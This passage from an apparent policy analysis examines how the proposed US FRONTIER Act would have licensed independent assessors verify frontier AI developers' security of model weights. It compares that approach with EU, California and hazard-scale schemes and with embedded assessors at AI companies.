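A developer whose framework leaves out state attackers, as Anthropic's security programme does, could pass the yearly audit, because the auditor compares its conduct with its promises. Only the IVO would judge whether it should have promised more. The bill also fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days, but not below the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would set.

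The size limits would also exempt a company with $4 billion in revenue over three years from needing an IVO, even if its weights were as dangerous as a larger rival's. The Under Secretary could raise the limits but not lower them.

### The month after a bad assessment

An IVO would report at least every six months, and each report would start a short timetable.

| Time after the report arrives | Step | Who receives the result |
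|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The IVO submits its findings and recommended fixes | The developer and the Under Secretary |
| By day 14 | The developer describes what it has done or will do | The IVO |
| Within 7 more days | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate | The developer |
| By day 30 | The developer passes on the key findings and the opinion | The Under Secretary |
| By day 30 | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | The public |

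The developer in the earlier example meets 58 of 60 requirements for SL4 but lacks hardware limits on outgoing data. If the IVO thought this made the risk unacceptable, it would have to report the gap. The developer might reply that installing these limits would take two years and offer to cut the number of staff with access in the meantime. A week later, the IVO would say whether that was enough. The public would read that the IVO had found a weakness, though the technical details might be removed.

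The public might not learn the IVO's opinion of the reply, because the developer has to publish only the original assessment. The opinion goes to the government, and the bill exempts assessment materials held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests.

Supplemental reports have the same problem. If an IVO decides between regular reports that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days, but nobody has to tell the public. A customer could keep relying on a favourable report for months after the IVO withdrew its support. Under ISO rules, by contrast, anyone who asks can find out whether a certifier has suspended a certificate.

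The bill does address the trouble FedRAMP's reviewers had with Microsoft. A developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO's report must describe any important limits on that access. A developer that withholds access faces a fine of up to $1 million a day.

### Failing without a fine

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer that violates the part of the bill on IVOs could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. These violations include refusing access, missing a filing and misleading the government, but not receiving an adverse assessment. A developer that kept to its own framework and filed its papers on time could therefore fail an assessment every six months without being fined.

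The government's stronger power is the emergency order. If an IVO finds that a model falls short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an order suspending or restricting the model. The order can be narrow, and can depend on whether particular security measures are in place. For example, it could ban the model's use in any data centre without the hardware limits.

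Much depends on how IVOs read the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. Read literally, these definitions might cover a dangerous model that a state could steal at any time. An IVO that read them this way would have to refer the case at once. If every IVO did so, the Secretary would have to decide within weeks whether to restrict most of the frontier industry. The Pentagon faced a smaller version of that choice in July 2026 and suspended its certification requirement.

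Emergency orders also expire quickly. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final one 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order after making a new finding. To restrict a model for the two years it took to install the hardware, the Secretary would need a final order and at least seven renewals. If the Secretary doesn't act, the restriction ends, whereas in most of the schemes with deadlines a company loses its permission unless an official extends it.

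### When an assessor loses its licence

IVOs would be under pressure from the other side too. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing two things:

- It identified the failure in a report and recommended a fix that would have been adequate.
- The failure resulted from the developer not carrying out that fix, and not from any defect in the IVO's own work.

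This is a clever answer to the problem in Gujarat, where auditors kept their clients by hiding failures, because an IVO that hid a failure would risk its whole business. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings, as engineering colleges re-checked the Gujarat readings. The bill doesn't require random checks, however.

The rule is harder to apply when no adequate defence is available. Suppose the only good defence is a chip that nobody makes. The IVO can't protect itself by recommending the chip, since the developer can hardly be at fault for not installing it. It could recommend that the developer stop using the model, or keep it off any system with an outside connection. An honest IVO would have to repeat that advice to a paying client every six months. An IVO could avoid doing so by assuming that theft was unlikely and finding the existing defences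 acceptable.

IVOs might also protect themselves by recommending every fix they can, since each recommendation would be useful evidence in their defense if something went wrong later. Reports could then fill up with minor fixes that hide the important ones.

The bill could even cause every assessor to lose its licence at once. Suppose there are three licensed IVOs, all three accept the same security feature on a widely used chip, and a researcher then shows that the feature doesn't work. If the developers' defences are inadequate without it, the Under Secretary is supposed to revoke all three licences, which would leave no licensed assessors. The Under Secretary would therefore be tempted to decide that the defences had been adequate after all.

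Losing its licence is also the main penalty an IVO faces. The bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless someone proves that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity is understandable, because few firms would do this work if one mistake could cost them billions. But thefts of weights are rare and hard to detect, so an IVO with poor methods might keep its licence for years.

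### Benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. The definition doesn't mention RAND's levels or any other fixed security standard. The invented figures below show how the verdict can fail to match the quality of the defences.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
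|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits of the model per year | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly chance that someone steals the weights | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that a theft leads to a $1 trillion disaster | 5% | 5% |
| Expected damage per year | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Result | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

B has half the risk of theft but fails because its model is less useful. A model's benefits are relevant to whether society should put up with it, and Judge Leventhal reasoned similarly about the car industry. But it would be a mistake to read the result as a security rating.

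The result also depends heavily on the chance that a theft leads to disaster, which nobody can measure. If the IVO put that chance at 60 per cent, A's expected damage would rise to $60 billion and A would fail too. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree by that much, and a developer may choose between them. It's also unclear which benefits count. If A's customers could switch to an equally good model from a competitor, A's model might add almost no benefit.

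The definition of catastrophic risk also has a gap, because it covers only harm from a single incident, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. A foreign government that stole a model to speed up its weapons research might not cause such an incident for years, yet RAND designed SL4 and SL5 with theft by governments in mind.

The bill therefore avoids failing every developer, but it could also hide the fact that none of them meets the security standard. Five developers at SL3 might all receive favourable assessments because their models are so useful. An IVO has to report deficiencies "in achieving acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, so it could leave out a missing defence that didn't change the verdict. The public would then see five favourable assessments without learning that a determined state could steal from all five developers.

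The government could prevent this without changing the bill, because the Under Secretary sets the minimum content of an assessment. The Under Secretary could require every report to state the RAND security level the developer has reached alongside the verdict on benefits and risks, which would keep the two questions separate. The Under Secretary must also approve each IVO's methods, and could require them to include RAND's levels. It is unknown whether officials would do either.

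### Supporters, critics and progress in Congress

Supporters like that the bill sets no fixed standard. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks, partly because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verification, argues that AI changes faster than legislation and that competing verifiers can improve their methods. That is a fair point about weight security, since RAND expected its own benchmarks to need correcting. But competition helps only if developers want the best verifier, and under Common Criteria, suppliers often looked for the cheapest one.

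OpenAI also supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. Hashim considers that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

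Critics of the FRONTIER Act want different changes. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The concern about records applies well to model weights, because an assessor who arrives in June can't check who read the weights in January if nobody kept a log. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for revealing a lot but still allowing action only on large events. It welcomes the faster incident reporting, which would give a developer 72 hours to report unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not harm followed.

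Some industry objections concern an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and the data that developers would have to share. The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the draft before introducing the Act.

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees had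 worked on that summer had reached the House floor. In November, three other House members, from both parties, announced an outline for separate legislation (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Even if the bill passed quickly, the first reports might not arrive until 2029. If it became law at the start of 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the middle of that year. Developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If that happened at the end of 2027, they would have until the end of 2028. Waiting for a licensed IVO does reduce the risk of repeating Europe's experience with medical devices, where the rules applied before there were enough certifiers. But the year would begin for every developer even if only one IVO had room, and only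 for one client.

### Security duties in Europe and California

Europe and California already have rules on the security of model weights, but neither sets a RAND level. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately. Under its voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, a developer states which attackers its defences should stop, then puts suitable defences in place. Those attackers must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the developer should expect given what its models can do.

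An EU regulator could use that last category to argue that a very capable model needs protection from states, and a developer could reply that no company has such protection. The code doesn't settle this disagreement. It is clearer about insiders, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 programme partly leaves out.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and allows fines if they break their own published frameworks. A developer that publicly promises SL4 and misses it has therefore broken the law, while one that promises SL3 and delivers it has complied, even though the first developer's weights might be safer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

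Such rules can't produce a universal failure unless every company overpromises, but they do make the promises public, so anyone can compare them. The law's effect depends largely on how officials apply it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties of this kind on developers, which could end the experiment early.

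### A hazard scale that requires matching safeguards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026 that names no sponsor, would instead have the government define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. The proposal bases the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

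Federal examiners would work inside the companies with full access to their facilities and models. They would check whether each model's safeguards matched its hazard level and protected it from theft. A developer couldn't choose its examiner or threaten to take its business elsewhere, so this part of the plan deals with the conflict of interest more directly than the FRONTIER Act does.

But a scale that sets safeguards for each level could again leave every developer failing. Biosafety levels work because some laboratories meet the highest one, and the rest can leave the most dangerous germs to them. If the new scale required SL4 for models that frontier developers already run, no company would qualify to hold them. The proposal doesn't explain what the examiners would do then. It calls for an implementation plan alongside the scale, where interim requirements and dates would fit naturally.

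Its penalties are better suited to a case where every developer fails. In defence work, liability could fall on companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent how safe their systems are. A contractor that admitted it couldn't stop a state attacker would be in a much better position than one that hid the fact.

| Scheme | Who decides how much security is enough | Who checks | Result of lacking SL4 defences |
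|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An IVO, using methods the government approved | The same IVO | Failure only if the risks outweigh the benefits |
| EU code | The developer, within broad limits | The European Commission | No automatic failure |
| SB 53 | The developer | California's attorney general | No failure unless the developer promised SL4 |
| Hazard scale | Federal agencies | Federal examiners | Failure if the model's hazard level requires SL4 |

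### Grading how much an audit can prove

Readers can't tell from any of these schemes how thorough the check was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit, to AAL-4, continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. An assurance level measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the strength of the defences, so a very thorough audit could leave little doubt that a developer is only at SL2.

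As with the pollution audits, false passes matter most when few companies comply, and a deeper audit reduces them. Suppose that one developer in ten meets a standard, and that an audit always passes those that do. If a shallow audit also passes 30 per cent of those that don't, only about 27 per cent of its passes are correct. If a deeper audit wrongly passes just 5 per cent, about 69 per cent of its passes are correct. A failing result from either audit would be reliable, because neither fails a developer that meets the standard.

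A certifier could publish the security level and the assurance level together, for example "SL3, confirmed at AAL-1". Such a label would have made RAND's reported rating of Anthropic more useful, since the dispute over it was about how much the reviewers could see. But customers might confuse the two levels. Buyers mistook Common Criteria's assurance levels for a measure of security, and a developer with a thorough audit and weak defences might advertise "AAL-3" by itself. Certifiers would do better to print the assurance level only next to the security level, preferably in words.

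### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have let assessors in without waiting for a law. METR has a team of six at Anthropic, and the company compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. In its October 2026 announcement, Anthropic promised not to veto the team's reports but kept the right to require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

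OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR now works inside both companies, so it might eventually be able to compare them if both agreed.

Unlike bank examiners, these assessors have no power over the company. The companies agreed to the arrangements voluntarily, and a developer that disliked a report could narrow the scope of the next one. No outside official reviews the redactions, whereas the Under Secretary would under the FRONTIER Act. Still, these assessors are learning how a developer's systems work from the inside, and any future certifier would want to hire people with that scarce experience.

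Outsiders can publish failures without the developer's agreement if they can test the product themselves. In August 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a leaderboard that lists failures to meet a minimum standard. The leaderboard covers safeguards against misuse, which researchers can test by using a model as any customer would. Testing weight security in the same way would mean trying to steal the weights. A public leaderboard for weight security would therefore need either the developers' consent or a law that gave assessors access.
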